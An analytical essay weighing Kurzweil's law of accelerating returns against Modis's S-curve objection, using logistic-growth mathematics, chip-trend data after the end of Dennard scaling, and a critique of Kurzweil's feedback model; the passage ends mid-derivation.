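# The S-curve objection to accelerating returns after the end of Dennard scaling

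## Exponential curves, S-curves and the computing trends in dispute

Ray Kurzweil, an author and inventor, argues that computing can keep growing at the pace it kept through the twentieth century. In his view, each way of building computers eventually reaches its limits, but its products help engineers build the next one, so overall growth stays exponential or becomes even faster. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, raises the S-curve objection that every exponential is the early part of an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, even when the growth comes from a chain of technologies.

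Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, wrote that any single method of building computers, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, accepts that a new S-curve often begins where the last one left off. They disagree about the envelope curve, the overall curve that a series of smaller S-curves traces. Kurzweil thinks the envelope for computing is exponential and will stay so through this century, while Modis thinks it is a larger S-curve. Both views allow for progress in one kind of chip to slow and for another technology to replace it, so neither event by itself would show who is right.

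Their main exchange ran from 2001 to 2012. Kurzweil expanded his 2001 essay into *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which put the "Singularity" in 2045. Kurzweil (2006) defines this as a future period in which technology changes so fast that it irreversibly alters human life. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* then asked Modis, a member of its editorial board, to review the book. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) accused Kurzweil of trusting mathematical functions where he should have looked for natural laws. He also criticized the data behind the graphs in the book's first chapter, which drew on fourteen lists of evolutionary milestones that Modis had gathered himself. He considered some of the lists weak, and one consisted of his own guesses. Modis admits that he gave up on the book around page 150, but he does address the passage near its end where Kurzweil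 concedes that exponentials eventually flatten. A short synopsis followed in 2011, and then the 2012 chapter, which sets out his case at greater length.

### The two curves

A quantity that grows exponentially increases by a constant percentage per unit of time, so its doubling time is fixed. Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in growth over time. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade, while one that doubles every two years grows 32-fold. Exponential growth is a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step up multiplies the value by the same factor.

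Kurzweil claims that computing has followed a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century on a logarithmic graph, where steady exponential growth would form a straight line, and the points curved upward. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by the time he wrote.

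The logistic curve, which is the simplest S-curve, comes from a different rule. Growth is proportional both to what the process has already achieved and to what remains below a fixed ceiling. Rabbits in a fenced field are the usual example. A few rabbits have few young, and a field full of rabbits has little grass left for more, so the population grows fastest in between. In symbols:

dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

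The solution is:

X(t) = M / (1 + exp(−a(t − t0)))

Here M is the ceiling, the level that the curve approaches. The midpoint, t0, is when the process reaches half the ceiling. The constant a sets the steepness and is also the growth rate at the start, while the ceiling is still far off. The penetration, p, is X/M, the fraction of the ceiling reached so far.

The first equation implies that the percentage growth rate at any moment is a(1 − p). A process at 10% penetration has therefore lost a tenth of its initial growth rate, and at the midpoint it has lost half. But the amount added per year keeps rising until the midpoint, where the logistic curve on an ordinary graph is steepest and begins to bend downward.

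Long before the midpoint, the term exp(−a(t − t0)) is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters, and the formula reduces to M exp(a(t − t0)), a plain exponential. Modis illustrates this with a ceiling of 100, a steepness of 0.1 and a midpoint at t = 50. With those values the two curves run as follows:

| Time t | Exponential | Logistic (also penetration, %) | Exponential's excess over logistic |
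|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 4.98 | 4.74 | 5.0% |
| 30 | 13.5 | 11.9 | 13.5% |
| 40 | 36.8 | 26.9 | 36.8% |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 100% |
| 60 | 272 | 73.1 | 272% |
| 70 | 739 | 88.1 | 739% |

The excess in the last column always equals p/(1 − p), so it depends only on penetration. The exponential in this example doubles about every seven units of time, or almost three times between t = 0 and t = 20. Over that span the gap never exceeds 5%, which ordinary scatter in historical data would hide. Both Kurzweil and Modis should therefore expect a good exponential fit from a young technology, so such a fit doesn't favor either view.

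### What "computing power" can mean

Much of the confusion comes from treating several quantities as one. At least six matter here, and the three named laws concern different quantities.

| Quantity | What it measures | Claim that concerns it |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Number of switches on one piece of silicon | Moore's law |
| Clock speed | Cycles per second | Dennard scaling |
| Speed of a single program | Time that one sequential task takes | None directly; it rose while Moore's law and Dennard scaling both held |
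| Price-performance | Computing speed per constant dollar | Law of accelerating returns |
| Energy per operation | Energy that one calculation uses | Dennard scaling |
| Total compute bought | Combined capacity of all the chips sold in a period | None alone; it also depends on spending |

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It does not describe how fast a chip runs. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points and projected that chips would carry 65,000 components by 1975, a doubling every year. He was counting the components on whichever chip gave the lowest cost per component, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the law's origin. In 1975, by then at Intel, he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years.

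People often quote Moore's law with a doubling time of 18 months, a figure that shows how easily transistor counts are confused with chip performance. Wikipedia's *Moore's law* traces it to David House, an Intel executive, who combined Moore's two-year doubling with the effects of smaller transistors and concluded that chip performance would double every 18 months. Modis presents the 18 months as a stage in the slowing of Moore's law itself, from 12 months to 18 to 24, and takes these adjustments as a hint of an S-curve. If House was talking about performance, the 18-month figure doesn't belong in that sequence, though the step from one year to two remains.

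Kurzweil also combines two quantities, transistor count and clock speed, into one measure. In the 2001 essay he starts from the doubling of transistors every 24 months, adds that the circuits "also run twice as fast" because electrons have less distance to travel, and multiplies the two to get a quadrupling of computational power.

Clock speed is only one factor in how fast a program runs. The running time equals the number of instructions divided by the instructions completed per cycle and again by the cycles per second. Designers can improve any of the three. According to the US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), IBM's Power 7 processor could complete six instructions per cycle at its peak and Intel's Pentium four, but on many programs such processors sustained only slightly more than one. The Council warns that clock speed can be a misleading measure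 of performance, but uses it as the measure in its own graph of the slowdown. The two had, however, risen together for a long time. Individual processors became about 10,000 times faster during the 1980s and 1990s, without large increases in cost or power.

Dennard scaling explains much of that run. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink the MOSFET, the standard transistor of modern chips. If engineers reduce its dimensions and voltage together, the smaller transistor switches faster and uses less power, and the power per unit of chip area stays constant. Chipmakers could then pack in more transistors and run them faster without making the chip any hotter. The Shape of Code's blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without the scaling rules, adding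 ever more transistors would eventually melt the device. But transistor counts went on growing after Dennard scaling ended, so their growth can't have depended on it that closely, at least not right away. Energy per operation has also kept falling by other means. The research organisation Epoch AI found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) that the energy efficiency of the leading chips for artificial intelligence (AI) rose by about 40% a year, doubling roughly every two years.

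Kurzweil prefers price-performance to all of these because it reflects every kind of ingenuity, including better computer design, and doesn't depend on transistors, so he can put a mechanical calculator from 1900 and a personal computer on the same graph. Modis objects that the ratio mixes rising performance with falling cost, and that each needs its own S-curve before anyone divides one by the other. That is a fair warning about extrapolation, but Kurzweil made his claim about price-performance, so that is the right measure for judging it.

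These measures can give very different results. Nvidia's GB300 performs about 200 times as well as its P100 but costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at its launch in 2016, after inflation, so its price-performance is about 37 times higher. Across AI chips, Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grows by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At the central estimate, it doubles about every 21 months.

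Total compute grows faster than compute per dollar because buyers also spend more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If computing power per dollar improves by 49% a year, spending has to rise by roughly 70% a year to account for the rest, though the two estimates may not count exactly the same things. The number of operations used to train a single leading language model has grown even faster, about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI (2026) attributes this to more chips, longer training and better chips, and only the last of these is a technical improvement in the hardware. Total compute could therefore grow exponentially for some years even if chips stopped improving, provided that buyers kept paying for more of it.

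### Why the end of Dennard scaling offers a test

Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s, after Kurzweil had published his law and before Modis wrote his 2012 chapter. Chipmakers could no longer keep lowering the voltage as they shrank transistors. From about 2004, clock speeds and single-processor performance, an important part of the trend, almost stopped rising, but the National Research Council found that the number of transistors per chip kept growing exponentially.

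In Kurzweil's arithmetic, twice the transistors and twice the speed quadruple computing power every two years, which means it doubles every year. Without the gain in speed, it doubles only every two years. At a constant price per chip, the doubling time of price-performance should have slipped from about one year towards two, unless engineers found something to replace the lost speed gains. On Kurzweil's account, they should have found a replacement, and the overall curve should show little sign of a slowdown. Modis would expect the overall curve to bend eventually, with pauses before then. He writes in *There Will Be No Singularity*, his 2011 synopsis, that slow periods separate one S-curve from the next.

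A third view is that growth may well have stayed steady, but only because the industry put more and more money and research into sustaining it. Testing this view also requires data on those inputs, because a graph of price-performance alone can't confirm or exclude it.

The test has weaknesses on both sides of the argument. Kurzweil's paradigms are whole methods of building computers, such as vacuum tubes or integrated circuits, and integrated circuits did not come to an end in 2004. They lost one source of improvement. If other chip designs made up for the loss, engineers would have worked around an obstacle within a paradigm, which is a smaller change than replacing one paradigm with another. On Modis's side, a bend in the curve after 2004 might mark the end of one small S-curve or the beginning of the end for the envelope, and the two would look much the same for some years.

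## The view that every exponential is the start of an S-curve

Modis argues that anything that grows by multiplying eventually competes for a limited resource, and that growth under such competition follows a logistic curve. Kurzweil sees a "knee" in his exponentials, a stage at which growth starts to look explosive. On a logistic curve, that stage comes when the process has already reached a sizable fraction of its ceiling. Modis concludes that only a modest factor of growth remains after the knee, far too little for a Singularity.

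### Competition for a finite niche

Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, argues that S-curve growth requires a "species" that can multiply and a niche of finite capacity. A new product counts as a species because each unit sold brings in more customers by word of mouth, and its niche is the market, which eventually fills up. Rumors and diseases spread by the same rule, since the number of new cases depends on how many people already have them and how many don't. Modis even considers the Soviet Union a better-defined species than the United States, because it appeared at a definite moment and kept a stable mix of cultures, while newcomers kept changing the American mix.

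A forecaster should identify the species and the limited resource before fitting a logistic curve. Modis allows skipping this step if the data already cover a large part of an S-curve and fit it well, because the fit itself is then evidence of logistic growth. This exception doesn't apply to a trend that still looks exponential, because the data cover only the early part of any S-curve. The argument about computing therefore depends on identifying the limited resource.

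Marketers used to ask Modis what would happen to a forecast if a competitor launched a powerful new product. He asked them how often that had happened during the years in his data. When they said "Many times," he told them that such launches were natural circumstances, already reflected in the curve. Only something without precedent in the data, such as a nuclear war, would be a valid reason to doubt the forecast. This argument works well for chips, because decades of transistor counts already reflect inventions, price wars and redesigns, so the promise of more inventions is no reason by itself to expect a higher ceiling. But Kurzweil can use the same reasoning. His data on computing go back to 1900 and include at least four changes of paradigm, so a new paradigm is also a natural circumstance in that longer record.

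Many people outside this dispute also expect exponential growth to level off. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the most widely used textbook on AI, observe that improvement in a given technology tends to accelerate at first and then level off. *Growth Models*, part of a textbook on technology forecasting, treats the long exponential run of semiconductors as unusual, since growth typically meets a physical, technological, economic or social limit. This general pattern supports Modis, because someone who knew nothing else about computing should probably bet on an S-curve. But it doesn't show when growth will start to slow, or that the curve is logistic, since the forecasting textbook mentions several formulas for S-shaped growth.

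*The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a page on Stanford's computer science site, relies on Modis for the stronger claim that exponential growth lacks any scientific or natural grounding. That goes too far, because the logistic equation itself produces exponential growth while the ceiling is far away. Modis was almost as sweeping in 2006, when he wrote that even explosions have a beginning, a maturity and an end that add up to a logistic curve. By 2012 he had made explosions the exception, writing that they are exponential but natural growth is not.

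### R-squared as a test of fit

Kurzweil reported R-squared, the square of the correlation coefficient, for his exponential fits. Modis objects that a curve can correlate perfectly with the data, giving an R-squared of 1, and still fit badly. For example, a nearly vertical straight line and a nearly horizontal one correlate perfectly, but either would describe the other very badly. He prefers to measure fit by the sum of the squared differences between data and curve, or by chi-square, which also weights each difference by the uncertainty of the data point. For US economic output, which Kurzweil had presented as exponential, Modis got a chi-square of 1,112 with a logistic curve and 3,250 with an exponential, and a lower value means a better fit.

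His example of the two lines is a little unfair, because a line Kurzweil fitted to the data by least squares would have roughly the right slope. But his conclusion is right for another reason. An exponential fitted to the logistic values in the earlier table from t = 0 to t = 50, as a straight line through their logarithms, has an R-squared of 0.994, even though by t = 50 the process has reached half its ceiling and lost half its initial growth rate. An R-squared close to 1 therefore can't distinguish Kurzweil's curve from Modis's.

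Comparing the curves by chi-square also gives the logistic an advantage. An exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best logistic fit can never be worse than the best exponential fit. This flexibility alone can't explain a threefold difference, but chi-square requires uncertainties that forecasters can usually only guess, as Modis admits in his 2007 paper.

Modis now uses R-squared himself. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) fits the growth rate of a logistic curve, which is bell-shaped, to thirteen milestones from the domestication of fire to the Internet, and places AI near the top of the bell. It reports an R-squared of 0.980, as well as the slope and intercept of the line that relates the fit to the data, which would reveal a badly tilted line like the one in his old example. But the earliest values are thousands of times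 smaller than the latest, so a few recent milestones largely determine the R-squared.

### The 13% rule

To estimate how far away the ceiling is, Modis first asks when an observer could tell a logistic curve from the exponential it resembles early on. As the earlier table showed, the exponential exceeds the logistic by p/(1 − p) of the current level. Dividing the exponential, M exp(a(t − t0)), by the logistic formula gives 1 + exp(a(t − t0)), and rearranging the logistic formula shows that exp(a(t − t0)) equals p/(1 − p).

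Modis thinks most readers will agree that a gap of 15% is too large to miss. If p is the current level as a fraction of the ceiling, setting p/(1 − p) to 0.15 gives p = 0.15/1.15, or about 13%. The ceiling is then about 7.7 times the current level (1/0.13), which Modis gives as about seven times.

His text describes the gap as a fraction of the final ceiling, but his table gives it as a fraction of the current level, which leads to a quite different rule. As a fraction of the ceiling, the gap is p²/(1 − p), which is still below 2% at 13% penetration and reaches 15% only at 32%, when little more than a threefold rise remains. The table's measure is more sensible because an observer who doesn't yet know the ceiling can only compare the curve with the current level.

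Under the rule, a trend that still looks exponential is below 13% of its ceiling, so it has what Modis calls "at least a 7-fold increase" ahead of it. The rule sets no maximum on the remaining growth, which could be a millionfold.

Modis takes the 10% threshold from biology. Survival is uncertain early in life, and he says forecasters usually treat 10% of final size as the end of "infant mortality". For example, a rabbit can eat a seedling less than a tenth as tall as the full-grown tree. By analogy, he argues, no process below 10% of its ceiling can have a serious impact on society, so a trend that has such an impact and still looks exponential must be between 10% and 13% of its ceiling. In his 2011 synopsis, he concluded that any trend approaching a knee has only a factor of 7 to 10 of growth left.

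Computing fits the 10% floor poorly. If the 10,000-fold gain in processor speed during the 1980s and 1990s came at an even pace, a processor from 1990 was about 1% as fast as one from 2000. Yet by 1990 the personal computer had already changed office work. Modis partly anticipates this objection. He remarks that a few centimeters may seem unimaginably large to a cell in the seedling's root, but he calls this an inappropriate point of view. However, people living through a technological change are in much the same position as the cell, because they can compare a new machine with older ones but don't know how good later ones will be.

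The 13% figure also depends on the logistic formula. Suppose that growth slows in proportion to 1 − (X/M)^ν instead of 1 − X/M, where a larger ν means that the slowdown comes later. This still gives an S-curve with a ceiling at M. The 15% gap then appears at:

p = (1 − 1.15^(−ν))^(1/ν)

With ν = 1, the gap appears at 13% of the ceiling, which is Modis's figure. With ν = 2, it appears at 49%, when only a doubling remains. With ν = ½, it appears at about 0.46%, with a roughly 220-fold rise still to come. Competition for a finite niche is a reason to expect some curve of this family, but it doesn't determine ν.

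### Three cases for placing the knee

An exponential has no knee, because it grows by the same percentage everywhere. Modis shows this by drawing one exponential four times with different vertical scales, so that the apparent knee moves from t = 70 in the first graph to t = 7 in the last. He therefore defines the knee as a level that most observers would call high, and admits that this is a source of bias. He then measures what fraction of its ceiling each of three well-documented processes had reached at the knee. He used the same three processes in 2006 and 2012.

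| Process | Knee as a share of the ceiling, 2006 review | Knee as a share of the ceiling, 2012 chapter |
|---|---|---|
| US oil production, cumulative | 10% | 7% |
| World population | 28% or 8%, depending on the date | 8% |
| Moore's law | About 3% | 12.5% |
| Growth remaining after the knee | Less than 30-fold, which he loosens to less than 100-fold | At most 14-fold |

Oil is the most useful of the three because the data extend well beyond the early phase. Modis found that an exponential fits cumulative US production about as well as a logistic curve from 1859 to 1951, when production had reached around 20% of the ceiling. He puts the knee in the early 1930s because cars had replaced almost all the horses used for personal transport by then. Production was then at 7% of the ceiling, which gives the factor of 14. In 2006 he had chosen a point at 10% of the ceiling.

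For population, the answer depends almost entirely on when the explosion is said to have begun. In the 2006 review, Modis himself dates it to around 1950, when the world had 2.5 billion people, or 28% of a ceiling of 9 billion. Some historians date it to the middle of the seventeenth century, when there were about 700 million people, or 8%. The 2012 chapter gives only the 8% figure but dates it to the middle of the nineteenth century, when the population was about 1.2 billion, or 13% of the same ceiling.

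Modis meant his three cases to show how far above a knee the ceiling usually lies. Moore's law can't serve as a test case, because nobody had observed its ceiling and he had to assume the distance. In both 2006 and 2012 he took the present as the knee, citing Kurzweil's remark that the knee was near, and derived the ceiling from the number of doublings that chipmakers still expected. In 2006 he allowed five doublings, which put the current transistor count at about 3% (1/32) of the ceiling. In 2012 he allowed three, which put it at 12.5%.

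The limit on future growth thus fell from less than 100-fold to at most 14-fold in six years. Modis dropped the 2006 margin of safety and cut the number of doublings left to Moore's law, which had set the 30-fold limit, from five to three. His argument could tolerate some imprecision in the limit if the knee had a fixed date, but the 2006 review uses two dates. For historical milestones, Modis accepts that the knee is at the present. For supercomputers, he doubts that Kurzweil's trend will continue to 2045, when a machine would reach 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), but he assumes it for the sake of argument. He then puts the knee in 2045 and allows less than a hundredfold rise afterwards, so that computing ends near 10²⁵ FLOP/s, where Kurzweil expected 10⁵⁰ and beyond.

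That second calculation allows for all the growth that Kurzweil needs before his Singularity and limits only the growth after it. If computing power doubles every year, moving the knee from 2006 to 2045 raises the ceiling by a factor of 2³⁹, or about 550 billion.

If the knee was in 2012, however, the rule allows only a 14-fold rise, and price-performance has already improved 37-fold from Nvidia's P100 of 2016 to its GB300. A defender could reply that chips built for AI started a new S-curve. That may be true, but then the 14-fold limit applies to one technology at a time, and Kurzweil never claimed that a single technology could grow without limit.

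### Small S-curves inside a larger one

Modis argues that a succession of technologies follows an S-curve, just as each technology does. He developed the idea in his 1994 paper *Fractal aspects of natural growth*, which breaks a logistic curve down into several smaller ones and includes computer sales at Digital Equipment Corporation as an example. A breakthrough opens a niche, growth fills it, and the next breakthrough opens another. These steps become larger and longer towards the middle of the overall curve, then smaller and shorter again, so Modis treats shortening product life cycles as a sign that the overall curve is nearing its ceiling.

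Modis offers two historical examples. Chemists discovered the stable elements over three centuries in four fairly distinct, regularly spaced phases, and the total followed a larger S-curve. Italy's railways spread in three waves with a similar overall shape. In both cases, someone who saw a new burst follow each slowdown could have wrongly concluded that the bursts would continue indefinitely.

The envelope argument also predicts pauses. Modis found that successive S-curves join most smoothly when the new process reaches 3% of its ceiling as the old one reaches about 90%, but growth still slows between them. AI Impacts, a research project that collects long technology records, describes many such pauses. The record for the highest superconducting temperature did not rise for 27 years from 1988. Particle accelerators improved much more slowly for 20 years from 1960, and the greatest light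 intensity produced plateaued for 17 years from 1943 and for 19 years from 1976. These records support Modis's picture of growth in steps. They also show that progress can resume after a quarter of a century, so a long pause is weak evidence that the envelope has reached its ceiling.

### What fixes the ceiling

The limits in Modis's two examples are plain, since there are only so many stable elements and a country has only so much land and traffic for railways. *Norvig's Law* gives the extreme case, that a technology that passes 50% penetration will never double again. Norvig coined the law in 1999 after reading that half of homes had a personal computer. It holds because a share can't exceed 100%. Norvig adds that whether the law applies depends on what one counts. Units sold can keep doubling as each person buys one, then two, then four, and Finland already had more than one cell phone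 per person.

Price-performance has no built-in maximum of this kind, so its ceiling has to come from physics or economics. *The Perils of Extrapolation* (Frase, 2011) quotes the science fiction writer Charles Stross on one physical limit, that a circuit can't have more components than it has atoms. This is surely right, but it limits the number of components on a chip, and Kurzweil already accepts that Moore's law will end. Stross's other example, transport, is more troubling for Kurzweil. Transport seemed to be improving exponentially, so writers of the 1950s expected flying cars and voyages to other planets, but it reached a plateau and the big breakthroughs came in communications instead. It is probably the best precedent for an envelope that levels off, because it had passed through several paradigms, from canals and railways to cars and aircraft, and no simple count like the number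 of elements set its limit.

Modis suggests that demand could limit the growth of computing. People no longer want faster cars or thinner pocket calculators, and he expects they will stop wanting more computing power at least 25 orders of magnitude below Kurzweil's 10⁵⁰ FLOP/s. That would still allow up to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which is more than Kurzweil's trend gives for 2045.

Modis's proposal to treat performance and cost as two separate logistic curves doesn't guarantee a ceiling on the ratio of performance to cost either. If performance levels off while cost falls along a logistic curve towards zero, cost eventually declines by a constant percentage each year, and the ratio then grows exponentially without limit. The ratio has a ceiling only if cost levels off above zero. Cost presumably must, since chips take materials and energy to make and run, but Modis doesn't estimate where.

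Modis's population data show how far an envelope can lie above the curve inside it. The 2012 chapter fits the twentieth century with a curve that levels off near the familiar 9 billion. A fit to the whole period since the time of Christ gives a ceiling of 1.75 trillion by the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75%. Modis says the world has reached 23% of this larger curve, but the 6 billion people alive in 2000 are only about 0.3% of 1.75 trillion. He calls the date far-fetched but defends the number as possible, because the forecaster Cesare Marchetti calculated that the Earth could support about a trillion people. On the larger curve, the population explosion began at less than 0.1% of the ceiling, below the 10% minimum set by Modis's own rule.

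Knowing that nothing grows forever is therefore little help in predicting what happens this century. Kurzweil accepts that growth has limits, but in a reply printed with Modis's chapter, he estimates that the physics of computation leaves room for "trillions fold" improvement. Even one trillionfold improvement is about 40 doublings. If computing followed a logistic curve with that much room from 2012 onwards, and began by doubling every year, it would not fall 15% behind the exponential until around 2049, within three doublings of the ceiling. With a doubling time of two years, that would happen around 2086. Computing could therefore follow an S-curve, as Modis argues, and still grow as much as Kurzweil expects by 2045.

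## The view that successive technologies keep the exponential going

Physics may allow a trillionfold improvement in computing, but engineers still have to work out how to achieve it. Kurzweil expects them to, because they have found ways to improve computing before. He supports this with a history of five paradigms and a small mathematical model, and he bases his forecasts on a formula he fitted to the speeds and prices of old machines.

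### Five paradigms and a proposed sixth

Kurzweil counts five paradigms of computing, starting with the electromechanical calculating machines of the 1890 US census. The second was the relay, a switch that an electromagnet opens and closes, used in the code-breaking machines of the Second World War. The third was the vacuum tube, used in the computer with which CBS predicted Eisenhower's election, and the fourth was the separate transistor, used in the computers of the first space launches. The fifth is the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one piece of silicon, and Moore's law describes only this paradigm. Price-performance had been improving for more than sixty years before the integrated circuit appeared around 1958, so Kurzweil sees no reason for the improvement to stop when Moore's law does.

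Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, describes how one paradigm replaces another. As a technology matures and its progress slows, the pressure to find an alternative grows and attracts research money. By then the successor is usually already in use in some niche. In the 1950s, for example, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until, around 1960, they could no longer maintain the vacuum. Transistors already had a strong market in portable radios by that time.

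This is a good reason not to treat the end of one technique as the end of progress. But the history contains only four handovers, and Kurzweil looked for them in a field he already knew had succeeded. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curve he wanted. Lanier wrote that a pessimist could choose Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and then the recent failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was winding down.

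Kurzweil replied that the trends become clearer as he adds more points. He asked whether Lanier really imagined that some calculating device from around 1901 had better price-performance than the devices of 2001. None did, but Lanier had questioned the shape of the curve, not whether computers had improved. The choice of machines affects that shape a lot, because a few early machines largely determine how much the curve bends upward. Kurzweil's 49 machines were "famous" ones rather than, say, the best value available each year.

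*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* gives some independent support for the bend. It follows computing from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, and it also describes growth faster than exponential. However, its appendix proposes chance mechanisms that could produce faster-than-exponential, exponential or slower growth, so the bend may not continue even if it was real over the twentieth century.

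Kurzweil also told Lanier that extra data points reveal a cascade of S-curves. But four successful handovers from one technology to the next can't rule out the larger S-curve that Modis expects, because it would also contain successful handovers while it was still far from its ceiling.

In 2001, Kurzweil called the sixth paradigm "obvious". He expected engineers to move from flat chips to circuits built in three dimensions. His model was the human brain, whose connections each perform only about 200 calculations per second, some ten million times slower than the electronic circuits of the time. The brain compensates by running a huge number of these connections in parallel, in three dimensions. He was especially hopeful about nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, and estimated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain.

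Kurzweil also listed three-dimensional silicon chips, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing as candidates. Such a broad list makes the prediction easy to fulfill. Stacked silicon chips are arguably still integrated circuits, while a computer made of self-organizing molecules would clearly be something new. Kurzweil's account of the transistor suggests a stricter test: whether the successor already has paying customers. In 2001 nanotube circuits worked only in laboratories, so they were much less advanced than transistors had been in 1960, but he thought flat chips still had ten to fifteen years left.

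### A model of the feedback

Kurzweil's model has two main quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

The 2001 essay writes the second equation as an integral, which amounts to the same thing. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and the solution is:

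W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t)

Knowledge and computing power therefore both grow exponentially, at the constant rate c₁c₂. This is the logistic equation without the factor 1 − X/M. With that factor, discoveries would become rarer as knowledge approached some maximum, and the same feedback would produce Modis's S-curve. Kurzweil assumes that there is no such maximum, or that it is too far away to matter. The model shows that feedback is enough for exponential growth if discoveries don't get harder to make, but it gives no reason to believe that they won't get harder.

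To get the double exponential, Kurzweil adds the money that people spend on computing, N, which he assumes grows exponentially as well. More spending means more computers at work, so knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V:

N = c₃ exp(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t) W

The growth rate of W is now c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially. With K as a constant, the solution is:

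W = K exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) exp(c₄t))

This is a true double exponential. The 2001 essay also claims double exponential growth, but the solution it prints is V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t), which simplifies to Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²) and grows only like exp(t²). Its growth rate rises by the same amount each year, while that of a double exponential rises by the same percentage. Kurzweil (2005) gives the correct solution in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. The mistake didn't affect his forecasts, which come from a separate formula.

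His stated doubling times also fit the corrected version better. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years around 1930, every two years around 1958 and every year around 2000. The growth rate therefore rose by about 1.5% a year between 1930 and 1958 and 1.7% a year between 1958 and 2000, a nearly constant percentage.

The model greatly overstates early spending on computing, however. It makes the growth rate proportional to spending (N), so if the growth rate tripled between the first half of the century and its end, spending should have tripled as well. Kurzweil put the resources available for computing at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. The model then implies that the world spent more than $300 billion a year on computing in the decades before 1950, when most of the equipment was calculators and punched-card machines. Spending must have risen far more than threefold,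 which means that each additional dollar did less to speed up progress than Kurzweil assumed.

A limit on spending would only partly weaken his case. If N stayed constant, the model would return to ordinary exponential growth. Price-performance would still double at regular intervals, but the doubling time would no longer shrink. This result again depends on discoveries staying equally easy to make.

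Kurzweil considers his model conservative because it adds the effects of innovations, whereas in practice they often multiply. A better circuit and a better processor design, for example, each increase the speed by some factor. In the appendix he tries two rules with stronger feedback. Under dW/dt = C^W, with C greater than 1, knowledge (W) becomes infinite at t = 1/ln C. Under dW/dt = W², it also becomes infinite in a finite time. He rejects both rules because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because the historical data look like a double exponential.

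Kurzweil also derives a double exponential without assuming any growth in spending. Robert Metcalfe, who invented Ethernet, proposed that the value of a network grows with the square of its number of users, n. Kurzweil thinks this overstates the value, since the Internet wouldn't become twice as useful to him if it doubled in size, and he proposes n log n instead. Adding a similar term to the equation for the growth of knowledge gives dW/dt = W + W ln W, whose solutions are double exponentials.

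All of these rules plausibly describe how people build on earlier work, yet they lead to anything from steady growth to infinity. Kurzweil uses the historical data to choose among them. The model therefore explains why the curve might have the shape he found, but adds little evidence that the shape will last.

### The fitted formula

Kurzweil's dated forecasts come from a formula that he fitted to the twentieth-century machines. It gives S, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

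S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

Since 20.40/6.00 is 3.4, the exponent rises from 6 − 11 = −5 in 1900 to 20.4 − 11 = 9.4 in 2000. Differentiating it gives the doubling time at any date, about 4.1 years divided by 3.4^((year − 1900)/100).

| Year | Exponent | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −5.0 | 0.00001 | 49 |
| 1950 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 27 |
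| 2000 | 9.4 | 2.5 billion | 14.5 |
| 2023 | 16.0 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 10.9 |
| 2026 | 17.0 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 10.5 |
| 2045 | 24.4 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8.3 |

The value for 2023 matters most to Kurzweil, because he puts the computing capacity of a human brain at roughly 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He correctly says that large errors in such estimates would change his forecasts little. At the formula's 2023 growth rate, an estimate ten times higher would delay the date by only about three years.

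Errors in the growth rate matter much more. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value of 14.5 months, $1,000 would buy about 8 times less computing in 2023 than the formula gives, 14 times less in 2026 and 5,600 times less in 2045. The double exponential is a modest correction for the first quarter of this century but accounts for much of the computing Kurzweil expects by the Singularity.

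The formula also accelerates later than his description of it suggests. He wrote in 2001 that computing power per dollar was already doubling every year, but the formula doesn't reach that rate until about 2015. His projections also count a different kind of operation from 2000 onwards. He assumes that computers will mostly do neural-network calculations, which he takes to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. He estimates that this change brings the later dates forward by about six years.

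Modis, who treats performance and cost as separate logistic curves, attributes the upward bend to dividing one by the other. Suppose that performance rises with steepness a and has reached penetration p, while cost falls with steepness b and has completed a fraction q of its fall to zero. The growth rate of the ratio is then:

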